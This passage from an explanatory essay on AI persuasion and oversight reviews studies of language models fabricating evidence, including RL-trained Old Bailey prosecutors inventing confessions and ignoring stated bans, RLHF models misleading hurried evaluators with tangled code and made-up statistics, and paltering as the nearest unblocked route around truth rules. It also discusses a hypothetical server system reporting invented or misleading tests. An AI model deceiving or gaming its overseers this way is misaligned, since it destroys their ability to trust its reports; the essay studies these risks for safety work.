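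Whether truth has an advantage therefore depends on the measure. In the conspiracy and quiz experiments, truth had no reliable advantage in how far a persuader could move people from where they would otherwise have been. But people in the quiz ended up agreeing with a truthful persuader much more often, because they often reach the right answer on their own. For the system's purposes, the relevant measure is the engineer's final answer. If she could have judged most proposals correctly by herself, she would probably approve a sound one without persuasion, whereas a dishonest request to approve an unsound one has to overcome what she already knows.

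### What human senders expect

People generally expect a statement to be believed more often when it is true than when it is a lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 1,011 Americans about everyday scenarios in which someone makes the same statement either truthfully or as a lie. In one, a car's owner tells a buyer that no dog has travelled in it. Respondents thought the buyer would believe this 46 per cent of the time if it was true and 27 per cent if it was a lie. When a guest praises a friend's cooking, the figures were 98 and 71 per cent.

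The researchers then tested such expectations by having 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and the other a story they had made up. A student earned $10 whenever a viewer believed a video. The students overestimated how often viewers would believe the true videos, expecting 67 per cent when the actual rate was 56 per cent. Their average estimate for the false videos was close, at 51 per cent compared with an actual 52 per cent. But they couldn't tell which lies would work, since their predictions for individual false videos had no correlation with how many viewers believed them.

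This mistake may keep some people honest. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let new students choose whether to record a true or a false video. When a false video paid $20 and a true one $10, but only if a viewer believed it, 67 per cent chose the true one. When students received the same amounts whether or not they were believed, only 18 per cent did.

The mistaken belief can't fully explain the choices, though. Even by the earlier students' expectations, a true video was worth 0.67 × $10 = $6.70 and a false one 0.51 × $20 = $10.20, so lying still looked more profitable. The researchers found that the mistaken belief, a moderate dislike of lying and some caution about risk could together account for the choices. Caution matters because the need to persuade a viewer also made the payment uncertain.

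An optimizer trained on results would presumably not share the students' mistake, though these experiments did not test this. Training on results reinforces whatever persuaded the listener, regardless of what the sender expected. If true and false messages succeed about equally often, such training would not favor the true ones. The optimizer could even do better than human liars, who can't predict which of their lies will succeed, because it would compare many attempts with their outcomes.

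However, a language model learns first from human writing, so it may start out with the human expectation that the truth will be more convincing, just as current models start out with something like an aversion to lying. It would lose that expectation only if it tried falsehoods often enough in training for their success to have an effect. The expectation might therefore protect an overseer from a human colleague's deception for a whole career, but from a trained system's deception only until training corrected it.

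### The price of a truth constraint

Suppose the company tells the server system to use only accurate claims. The system may have to give up some persuasiveness to obey this truth constraint. Costello and colleagues tested such a constraint in Study 3. They told the standard GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on, and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. The table compares the result with those of the two earlier studies.

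| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Barring the models from using falsehoods reduced the persuasive effect of the debunking model, which was usually right, by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The promoting model, which was usually wrong, lost more than seven of its twelve points.

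The exact size of the second effect is less certain. Study 3 recruited its participants separately from Study 2, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the constrained or the free model. Study 3's participants were about eleven years younger on average, although Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how easily people changed their minds. The researchers also treat all of Study 3's results as exploratory because they did not preregister the study.

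The constrained model also sometimes failed to argue for the theory, in 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was meant to promote one. Often it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. A system optimized to raise belief would not have switched to arguing against the theory. When the constrained model did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the free model's effect, so the constraint might reduce an optimized system's effect by only about a third instead of about 60 per cent. But the cases that the model abandoned were probably those where the true facts gave the theory the least support. A system that persisted with them would presumably have been less persuasive there than in the rest, so the reduction would be somewhere between the two figures.

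Under the constraint, the promoting model wrote conversations of about the same length, with nearly as many relevant, checkable claims on average (12.0 in Study 3, compared with 12.6 in Study 2). This is hard to reconcile with the political experiments, where true and false claims seemed to persuade equally well and only their number mattered. If that were the full story, replacing false claims with true ones should not have made the model less persuasive.

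The two findings can both be right if persuasion depends on which true claims are available. Most policies have plenty of true facts on either side, so a model gains little by inventing more. The facts that would prove a false conspiracy theory do not exist, but a model that is free to lie can invent them. On this explanation, lying helps because the model can always supply the claim its case needs, even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones of the same kind.

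The server example works the same way. The system's most persuasive claim to the engineer would be that it cut the power in a test and recovered every order. If the change is sound, the system can run that test and report the result, so the truth constraint requires the effort of a test but hardly reduces its persuasiveness. If the change is unsound, the test would go badly, and the system could make the claim only by inventing a result. Under the truth constraint, it would have to rely on true facts that are less relevant.

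Arguments for the false side were still somewhat persuasive under the truth constraint. Much of that persuasion probably came from paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. The drop in persuasion under a truth constraint therefore understates the drop that honest argument would cause. A message that mentions only the faster site satisfies the constraint, but it isn't honest argument because it leaves out the lost orders. Honest argument about a false theory would have to include the evidence against it. Belief fell in the conversations where the model changed sides, which gives some idea of the effect this would have. Compared with full honesty, then, falsehood in these cases accounted for the whole rise in belief and also prevented a fall.

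The experiments measured changes in belief, which don't translate directly into chances of approval. But they support the assumption in the earlier net value illustration that winning approval honestly is much harder when the proposal is bad.

The constraint also has to be imposed, because a model's ordinary safeguards may not supply it. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their ordinary safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly promoted the theories as instructed, and raised belief by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points respectively. When they argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points, so again neither side had a consistent advantage. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21 per cent of conversations. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief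 fell by 14.0 points.

Only 3.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, so it behaved much as if its prompt had told it to be truthful, though the prompt had not. For the other three models, the share of false claims when promoting a theory ranged from 40.7 per cent for Claude to 88.6 per cent for Gemini. Claude had the lowest share of the three and was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with the idea that lying more does not by itself make a model more persuasive.

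### After the lie, and on the record

The system's net gain from lying also depends on what happens if the engineer finds out. In the conspiracy studies, everyone who had heard an AI argue for a theory then learned that it might have used false information. In a second conversation, a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the AI argued for it. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points lower.

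In Study 4, people who had heard the case against the theory kept their new view after the same kind of correction. Scrutiny therefore undid persuasion towards the false view but not towards the true one. An overseer needs this kind of asymmetry because it gives honest argument an advantage it didn't have in the first conversation. But the conditions were very favourable, since the correcting model had the full transcript, including the persuader's instructions, and corrected people immediately. If an engineer learns about the invented test a month later, after a power cut, correcting her beliefs won't get the orders back.

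Study 4 also suggests that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was statistically significant, although both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues think people may have been more cautious about sharing something that could turn out to be false.

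Approving a database change is more like posting a claim than privately believing it, because the engineer's name goes on the approval. If she is as cautious about approving as people are about posting, a false argument would win fewer approvals than its effect on her beliefs would suggest. This is only an analogy, and the posts were imaginary, but such caution would benefit companies that record who approved what and why.

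### From paid participants to professional overseers

All of these participants were paid volunteers, most of them recruited online. The video viewers only watched, and the rest took part in a text chat. The typical AI conversation lasted about 5 minutes in the first three conspiracy studies and about 10 in the fourth. Conversations in the debater experiments lasted around 14 minutes. None of the people persuaded was a professional overseer whose job depended on correctly judging a proposal in their own field.

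Some of these differences probably make overseers look easier to persuade in the experiments than they really are. The quiz takers could not search the web, while the engineer can look at the logs. In the debater experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points with people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 with those who knew little. Costello and colleagues found that people who often used AI were harder to persuade in either direction, and an engineer who reads AI requests all day uses it often. However, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and she may trust it too.

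Other differences suggest the opposite. People had heard of the conspiracy theories and had some reason to doubt them, while a proposal from the server system may be new to everyone but the system. The models were also mostly following an instruction to persuade. Apart from the selection by reward model, they had not been rewarded for persuasion in training, and a system that had been might persuade better in both true and false cases.

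The effects on attitudes carry over to at least one small action. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate it to Save the Children. Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person. However, giving away part of a pound is a much smaller decision than risking a company's orders.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, where the conversation may take place months before the vote, but less so for the engineer, who may approve the change while she still has the request open.

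## Which route training finds when only belief change is rewarded

Training on approval can reinforce only behaviour that the system tries, so it cannot reinforce a kind of message that the system never writes, however well that message would work. Even when the system does try a behaviour, it may take many trials before the behaviour has occurred often enough to be reinforced. The system may therefore settle on an effective behaviour that it tried early and often, and never reach a better one.

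### Why common behaviour gets ahead

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the expected push towards a behaviour at each step is proportional to

p(r − r̄),

where p is how often the system tries the behaviour, r is the average reward the behaviour earns, and r̄ is the average reward over everything the system tries.

Suppose the server system is still in training and engineers approve half of its requests. One draft in ten reports an invented power-cut test, and engineers approve 80 per cent of these. One draft in a thousand works out which orders a power cut would lose and how the company could recover them, and engineers approve 90 per cent of these. The careful draft is better even if only approval counts. But the push towards the invented test is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03, while the push towards the careful draft is 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.0004, 75 times weaker.

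The careful draft then falls further behind. As more drafts include the invented test, the average approval rate climbs towards 80 per cent, so the careful draft's advantage over the average shrinks from 40 points towards 10. Training may also miss the careful draft by chance, since a draft that turns up on average once in a thousand attempts has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first thousand.

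The same arithmetic favors honesty when most drafts are honest. Current models start out with something like an aversion to lying, and perhaps with the human expectation that the truth is more convincing. Both would make fabrication rare at first, so training would need more samples to find it. How much this helps depends on how rare fabrication is before training starts.

### An AI prosecutor and an AI juror

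Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another plays the juror and knows only the outline of the case and what the prosecutor says. The prosecutor makes three speeches. After each one, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty and explains its reasoning, which the prosecutor can use in the next speech.

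A fabrication here is a factual claim unsupported by the evidence the speaker was given. Because that evidence is a fixed list, a third party can measure fabrication by checking the speaker's claims against it.

The prosecutor's reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's belief in guilt before the first speech, μ₃ is its belief after the third, and r_f is a score for putting the answer in the right format. This is an outcome-only reward, since it pays for the change in the listener's belief and ignores how the prosecutor produced it. In the net value formula from earlier, it leaves out the effort, the chance of detection and the loss on detection, and keeps only the gain from persuading. It also pays the same for convicting the innocent as for convicting the guilty. The prosecutor's ordinary instructions did include a request to be honest about what it presented, but its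 reward didn't depend on complying.

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models with about four and eight billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. Training ran for 100 steps on 1,121 cases, and the remaining 100 cases were the test set. The juror was either neutral, starting at a 50 per cent probability of guilt, or sceptical, starting at 10 per cent with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

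Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the sceptical juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. This juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.9, and both models ended close to it.

They also fabricated far more evidence, going from about one made-up claim per game against the sceptical juror before training to more than six after 100 steps. Wei and colleagues call methods such as fabrication, distortion of real evidence and threats "misaligned strategies", and the number of different ones used per game rose by more than 25 per cent.

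The models were already producing one fabrication per game when training began, even though they had been asked to be honest, so training did not need thousands of attempts to discover lying. Any aversion they had to lying was too weak to keep fabrication rare.

One of the test cases shows how the extra fabrications arise. Two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's first speech relied mostly on real evidence, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed. The juror's estimate rose to 0.45, and its explanation listed an eyewitness to the theft or a confession as still missing. In the second speech, the prosecutor cited a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from the public house where the men had met the sailor. Neither was in the record, and surveillance video did not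 exist at the time of the trial, which took place no later than 1913.

The juror had in effect told the prosecutor what to invent. This fits the explanation that the conspiracy experiments suggested, that lying helps because a liar can always supply the claim its case needs. An honest prosecutor who hears that the juror wants a confession can't offer one, because the record doesn't contain one.

It also explains why scepticism made fabrication worse, which seems to contradict the earlier section, where a demanding standard of approval looked likely to favour honest argument. At the end of training, 73 per cent of the smaller model's games against the neutral juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all of its games against the sceptical one. But the sceptical juror could not check anything, and its instructions told it that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always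 true". A record holds a limited amount of real evidence, and if convincing the juror takes more than that, the prosecutor has to invent the rest. An engineer who demands proof of safety but never opens the logs would be in the same position.

The habit of fabricating carried over to two conversations that were not part of the training. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist persuades a patient to change habits that affect energy levels. Both models fabricated substantially more in these settings after the courtroom training, and the larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled. Having learned to fabricate in court, the models could do it in these settings without further training.

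### What the juror rewarded

If only fabrication moved the juror, the result would have little to do with discovery. Wei and colleagues therefore looked at which strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief across 8,800 games from the two models, all against the sceptical juror. Some prosecutors had their ordinary instructions, some had to use a single strategy from a list of 42, and some saw the whole list with 11 strategies marked as forbidden. An auditing model recorded which strategies appeared in each game.

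For each strategy, the researchers roughly tested whether games that used it ended with a higher belief in guilt than one would expect from the case and the instructions. A simple correlation between strategy and final belief would be misleading, because some cases are easier to prove than others and some instructions produce better speeches.

The strategies most strongly associated with belief in guilt included misrepresentation (distorting a real piece of evidence), false information, and "belief coercion", in which the prosecutor tells the juror what its probability ought to be. Logical appeal also ranked high, as did anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point for what follows. Both argument and fabrication could therefore sway the juror. Wei and colleagues write that the reward lets training favour whichever effective behaviours are "easiest to discover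 and exploit".

These are correlations, and they could mislead in either direction. A forceful speech probably contains more strategies of every kind, so some strategies may look more effective than they are because they appear in forceful speeches. A prosecutor may also turn to fabrication when a juror resists, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is. Belief coercion may be a special case. The juror had to finish with a single number, and a model might copy a number the prosecutor has just asserted, which a person would be less likely to do.

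The correlations also don't explain why training increased fabrication so much when logical appeal worked as well. The most likely reason is that logical appeal had less room to increase. Prosecutors argue from the evidence by default, so most speeches presumably contained some logic before training. A prosecutor with ten pieces of evidence also soon runs out of inferences to draw from them, but can always invent more evidence.

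### Fabrications the model does not recognise

A model can make a false claim without registering that it is false, so an invented confession may not be the deliberate lie it looks like. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training, 100 per stage for each model, and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw the evidence and judged the claim outside the trial. In the other, it was back in the middle of its own prosecution, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the court record.

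Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but models from later in training were worse at recognising them. Models in the middle of a prosecution also accepted more fabrications as true than models outside it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, not deception. The courtroom version of the test is weak evidence for this, because a model playing a prosecutor might stay in character by telling the judge that a false claim is true. The errors outside the trial are harder to explain that way. Asking for confirmation may therefore not help an overseer. If the engineer asks the server system whether it ran the power-cut test, the system may say yes because it can no longer tell that it didn't.

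It also makes sense that the later fabrications were crude, because the juror couldn't compare claims with the record. A plausible fabrication earned no more reward than a ridiculous one, so training didn't favor plausible ones.

### Trying to keep the prosecutor honest

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which methods it may use. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and strictly banned the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2 per cent in the smaller model and 13.8 per cent in the larger. Training on examples without misaligned strategies helped more. The researchers had models argue 200 of the cases, kept only the games without those strategies, and trained the prosecutors to imitate them. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, reduced misaligned strategies by 45.1 per cent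 in the smaller prosecutor but only 16.4 per cent in the larger. Examples from the prosecutor's own model reduced them by 19.2 and 27.2 per cent, respectively.

Most of this faded once training switched to the outcome-only reward. The models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat less misaligned than the rest.

The model broke the ban even after restating it. In an assault case against a man named Harvey, the model, acting as prosecutor, wrote a plan that listed the forbidden methods and promised to avoid them. It then quoted a letter that did not exist. It dated the letter 1 November 1849 and called this a week before the assault, which had happened on 3 November. The letter was meant to prove that Harvey had made threats, but the quoted text was addressed to him and threatened him. The model had learned to state the rules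 without applying them, so an overseer who reads its reasoning would be reassured by a promise that the model breaks a few lines later.

The second remedy changes the reward. An auditing model checked each game for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one it had used, a third of the most it could gain by persuading the sceptical juror. The auditor could catch fabrication much more easily than the juror because it had the list of evidence. The table gives the results after 200 steps of this training, with the full list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt.

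| Prosecutor | Starting point | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Penalties therefore cut misaligned strategies by more than half, and the prosecutors still became more persuasive, though by less than under the outcome-only reward. That reward had increased belief shift by about 76 per cent for the smaller model and 132 per cent for the larger. Without examples, the penalized models achieved roughly a third and a fifth of those gains, respectively, in twice as many steps. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

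Honest argument seems to be at a disadvantage partly because models don't find the more persuasive honest arguments in training. With examples of honest argument from GPT-5.4-mini, the larger model's gain nearly doubled, from 26.0 to 48.5 per cent. The examples would not have helped much if honest argument were simply weaker. The model apparently could make more persuasive arguments within the rules but had not found them by itself. The smaller model gained only a few points from the same examples, so its disadvantage may reflect a lack of ability. Examples from a model's own earlier games made little difference to its final result, as one would expect if it had never tried the better arguments.

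In the stolen clothes case, a penalized prosecutor persuaded the juror without inventing a confession. It relied on the constable's testimony and the defendants' false denials, and by the second speech the juror's belief had reached 0.82 and it voted to convict. The penalty did not cover omissions, and the speeches left out the testimony of Ackerman's wife, who said she had carried the bag into the front room herself, so they fall short of honest argument.

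Penalties reduced threats, coercion and similar pressure more than they reduced false or distorted claims. This may be partly because the penalty counted each strategy once per game, however often the prosecutor used it. Going from six fabrications to one left the penalty unchanged, and only eliminating the last one removed the 0.3 penalty. A model that improves by small steps therefore gets no reward for most of them. Penalizing each fabricated claim would reward every step, but it would also give the prosecutor a reason to make fewer claims of any kind.

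The third remedy was to train the prosecutors to recognise their own fabrications. They learned to do this almost perfectly, but their use of misaligned strategies hardly changed. The penalties, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the models noticeably better at recognising fabrications. This weakens the idea that the prosecutors fabricated mainly because they couldn't tell they were doing it, and fits the behaviour of an optimizer indifferent to means.

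Another approach is to reward a persuader during the conversation instead of only at the end. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) compares three rewards: one for reaching the goal, one that adds a judge's score for strategy, and one for progress along the way. Rewards for progress should reduce the training needed to find effective messages, because they credit the specific messages that helped. This would apply to manipulative messages as well as honest ones, unless the reward distinguishes between them.

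### How far the courtroom results carry

The prosecutors were small models. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version, which is still small compared with the systems companies use for serious work. Larger models might fabricate less at the start, which would make fabrication harder for training to discover, or they might find honest arguments that the small ones missed. They might also fabricate more skilfully.

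The same model served as juror and auditor, so the two roles could share blind spots. If the auditor missed a kind of distortion that also persuaded the juror, training with penalties would push the prosecutor towards it. Results were similar with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the findings are less likely to depend on one model's quirks as a juror. Human reviewers checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95 per cent of them. However, those games came from untrained and penalized prosecutors, so the check did not cover the outcome-only prosecutors, which fabricated the most. The auditor probably undercounted fabrications, because it was instructed not to count doubtful cases.

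The juror was also an AI, so the experiment is more relevant than the studies of quiz takers when the overseer is a model, as it often is in training. For human overseers, the results are evidence by analogy. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of persuasive messages with people's and found only slight agreement. Models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to arguments that stayed close to the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. An AI juror may therefore give more weight to an invented forensic expert than a human jury would, and so train the prosecutor to invent more of them.

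AI listeners can be very easy to persuade of falsehoods. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which sustained pressure led models to assert that the Earth is flat. The title of an August 2026 paper by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues states a similar finding, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. However, according to research summarized in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. A company that uses a small model to approve the server system's requests would save on computing, but it might train the system against the listener most likely to reward fabrication.

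### Approval from people in a hurry

There is older evidence that training on approval can produce models that mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Because asking people to rate every answer is expensive, the model usually trains against an automatic substitute for their ratings. The researchers neither told the models to deceive anyone nor designed the rewards to provoke deception.

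The models answered questions about long passages, arguing for their answers, and wrote programs to solve problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. They were more like real overseers than the participants in the persuasion experiments were, because their job was to accept or reject an AI's work and they earned more for judging correctly.

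After training, evaluators approved more of the output, but it was correct hardly more often than before. Approval of programs rose by 14.3 percentage points. On the question-answering task, approval rose by 6.0 points with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and by 9.4 points with one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs much more often, as the table shows.

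| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when judging programs from the trained model.

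The programming result shows how exploiting an overseer's weakness becomes the easiest thing for a model to learn. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Its programs were also more tangled, which made the errors harder to find by reading. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but it was clearly structured and its error was easy to locate, so the evaluator would have rejected it.

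On the question-answering task, too, the model invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The Old Bailey prosecutors' fabrications instead became easier to spot. The difference probably lies in the overseer, since training seems to make fabrications only as convincing as the overseer requires. Human evaluators had the passage in front of them and could reject evidence that was obviously wrong, and a reward model trained on human judgments would penalize some of that evidence during training. The juror had nothing to check claims against.

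These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. They do not show how an expert with several hours would have done. But many human ratings are made in a hurry, and an engineer with thirty requests in her queue may spend less than ten minutes on each.

Training for persuasion doesn't always make a model much more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 835 Americans changed their views on ten political questions after reading texts from models at different stages of training. The first stage trained the model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. Further training on a collection of persuasive arguments increased its texts' effect by 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage trained it to prefer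 the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, and added almost nothing (0.03).

The third stage resembles training on approval, since it favours whatever moved readers more. But the model compared existing arguments and did not try new ones on a listener, so it could not discover a better method. Very cautious training settings may also have limited the effect. Even so, the result suggests that the danger in outcome-only training comes partly from letting a system experiment on its overseer. In the British political experiments, selecting among fresh drafts at each turn increased persuasion, while imitating successful conversations did not, so researchers have not settled which kind of training matters most.

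### Correct answers with unconvincing explanations

To avoid this, a developer could reward correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the same two tasks with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less than after training on the substitute for approval. But approval rose only slightly or fell.

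On the questions, the model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, so it never learned to argue well for that answer. Its weak explanations often left evaluators unsure, which counted as withholding approval. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Evaluators can partly judge a program by running it, but with only three minutes to read a long passage, they depend on the explanation to judge an answer about it.

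An AI can be right without explaining itself convincingly. A server system trained only to propose good database changes might be right about nearly all of them, but the engineer might not be able to tell that they are good. She would then reject sound proposals, and the company would have a reason to go back to rewarding approval. For honest argument to compete with manipulation, training has to reward clear explanation as well as correctness, without rewarding approval alone.

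## What remains cheap when lying is forbidden

If the company forbids the server system to lie and enforces the rule perfectly, the system can no longer cite the power-cut test it invented. But if it is optimized to win approval by any permitted method, it will still send whichever remaining message wins approval with the least effort, and that message may be nearly as misleading as the banned one.

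### The nearest permitted neighbour

AI alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If a system chooses actions by their results and people forbid the action with the best result, the system moves to the best action they haven't forbidden. That action is often very similar to the forbidden one, because a small change usually preserves whatever made it work. The invented test works because it convinces the engineer that a power cut won't lose any orders. The system could produce the same belief by cutting the power at four in the morning, when nobody is ordering anything, and truthfully reporting that the power cut lost no orders.

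Something similar happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a tournament whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from the battle to carry fuel. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers changed the rules to slow the swap down. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a fleet stay agile by having damaged ships sink themselves.

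The problem arises only under three conditions. First, the system chooses by consequences, or by some other search in which an option similar to a forbidden one passes the same test. Second, there are too many similar options for people to check them all. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square does the same job. Third, the system's objective falls short of what people want. A chess program's objective doesn't, because the definition of checkmate settles what counts as winning, so the program needs no list of forbidden bad moves. The server system meets all three conditions. It selects actions by their consequences, whatever the means, and there are countless ways to give the same impression in English. Its objective is the engineer's approval, whether or not she understands what she is approving.

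The system might instead learn the general rule behind the bans. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. After a few such bans, a system that generalizes well might infer, as children easily do, that it shouldn't break vases at all.

Whether it works for a machine depends on which rule is the simplest that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a learner would probably find it. With influence, the intended rule is "don't mislead the engineer", but every example the system gets is a message that somebody noticed and objected to. "Don't write anything that people will notice and object to" fits those examples at least as well. A system that learned that rule would become better at manipulation that nobody notices.

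### From full disclosure to a false test

The table lists messages the system could send about the database change, roughly from the most honest to the least.

| Method | What the system writes | Does it break a rule against lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The site will be faster, but a power cut could lose the last second of orders | No |
| Selective emphasis | Ten paragraphs on speed and half a sentence on the lost orders | No |
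| Framing | "Every order more than a second old is safe in a power cut" | No |
| Omission | The site will be faster | No |
| Flattery | "Nobody here understands databases as well as you do" | Only if someone can show that the system had reason to think otherwise |
| Misleading test | "I cut the power and lost no orders", after a test at 4 a.m. | No |
| False test | "I cut the power and lost no orders", after no test | Yes |

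Flattery is hard to classify because it doesn't mention the database. But the last two messages use exactly the same words, and only one of them is a lie. The engineer has to know whether the test took place to tell them apart, and she also has to know when it took place to see that the true one is misleading.

### Why the first small distortion matters most

We can use a small model with illustrative numbers to see how different penalties affect the system's choice. Let m measure how distorted a message is, from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for the false test, and suppose that distortion adds 40m to the expected value of approval. If approval is worth 100, as in the earlier illustration, the false test raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. With no rule, the system chooses m = 1.

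A rule against literal lies would move it only slightly below 1, to the 4 a.m. test. Suppose the company is stricter and punishes any message above m = 0.4 so heavily that the system never sends one. The system then sends a message at exactly m = 0.4 and gains 16.

Now suppose the company replaces the ban with a penalty of 100m². The system maximizes

40m − 100m²,

which peaks where 40 − 200m = 0, at m = 0.2. Under this penalty the false test costs the system 100, two and a half times what it gains, and yet the system still distorts a little. Making the penalty ten times heavier moves its choice only to m = 0.02. The lying costs in Kartik's model have the same shape, so a slight exaggeration costs almost nothing.

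Full disclosure is the best choice only if the penalty is at least 40m at every level of distortion. A penalty that grows smoothly therefore has to rise by at least 40 per unit from the very start. (A flat penalty of 40 for any distortion at all would also work, but only if the overseer caught even the slightest.)

The penalty that matters is therefore the one on the first small distortion, where rules are vaguest. Most engineers would agree that a made-up test is unacceptable, but they would be less likely to agree on whether the lost orders belong in the first paragraph or the fourth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI responses contained paltering, vague qualifiers and other misleading or empty language. Their agreement was barely better than chance, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

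Small distortions are also harder to catch. Suppose the engineer notices a distortion of 0.1 one time in twenty, and a forged test result half the time. The small distortion gains the system 4, so the fine needed to cancel it is 4/0.05 = 80. The forged result gains 40, so the fine is 40/0.5 = 80 as well. The company would have to punish a slightly lopsided summary as severely as a forged test result, and it probably wouldn't, since the summary might just be clumsy writing.

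The model assumes that each step of distortion gains as much as the one before. If distortion gained almost nothing until it became outright falsehood, a modest penalty would keep the system honest. But research on human negotiators suggests that the early steps already gain a lot.

### How much paltering achieves

Paltering seems to be common in business. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, surveyed 184 executives taking a negotiation course. Of these, 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they lied outright that often. About a third regarded their own palters as honest.

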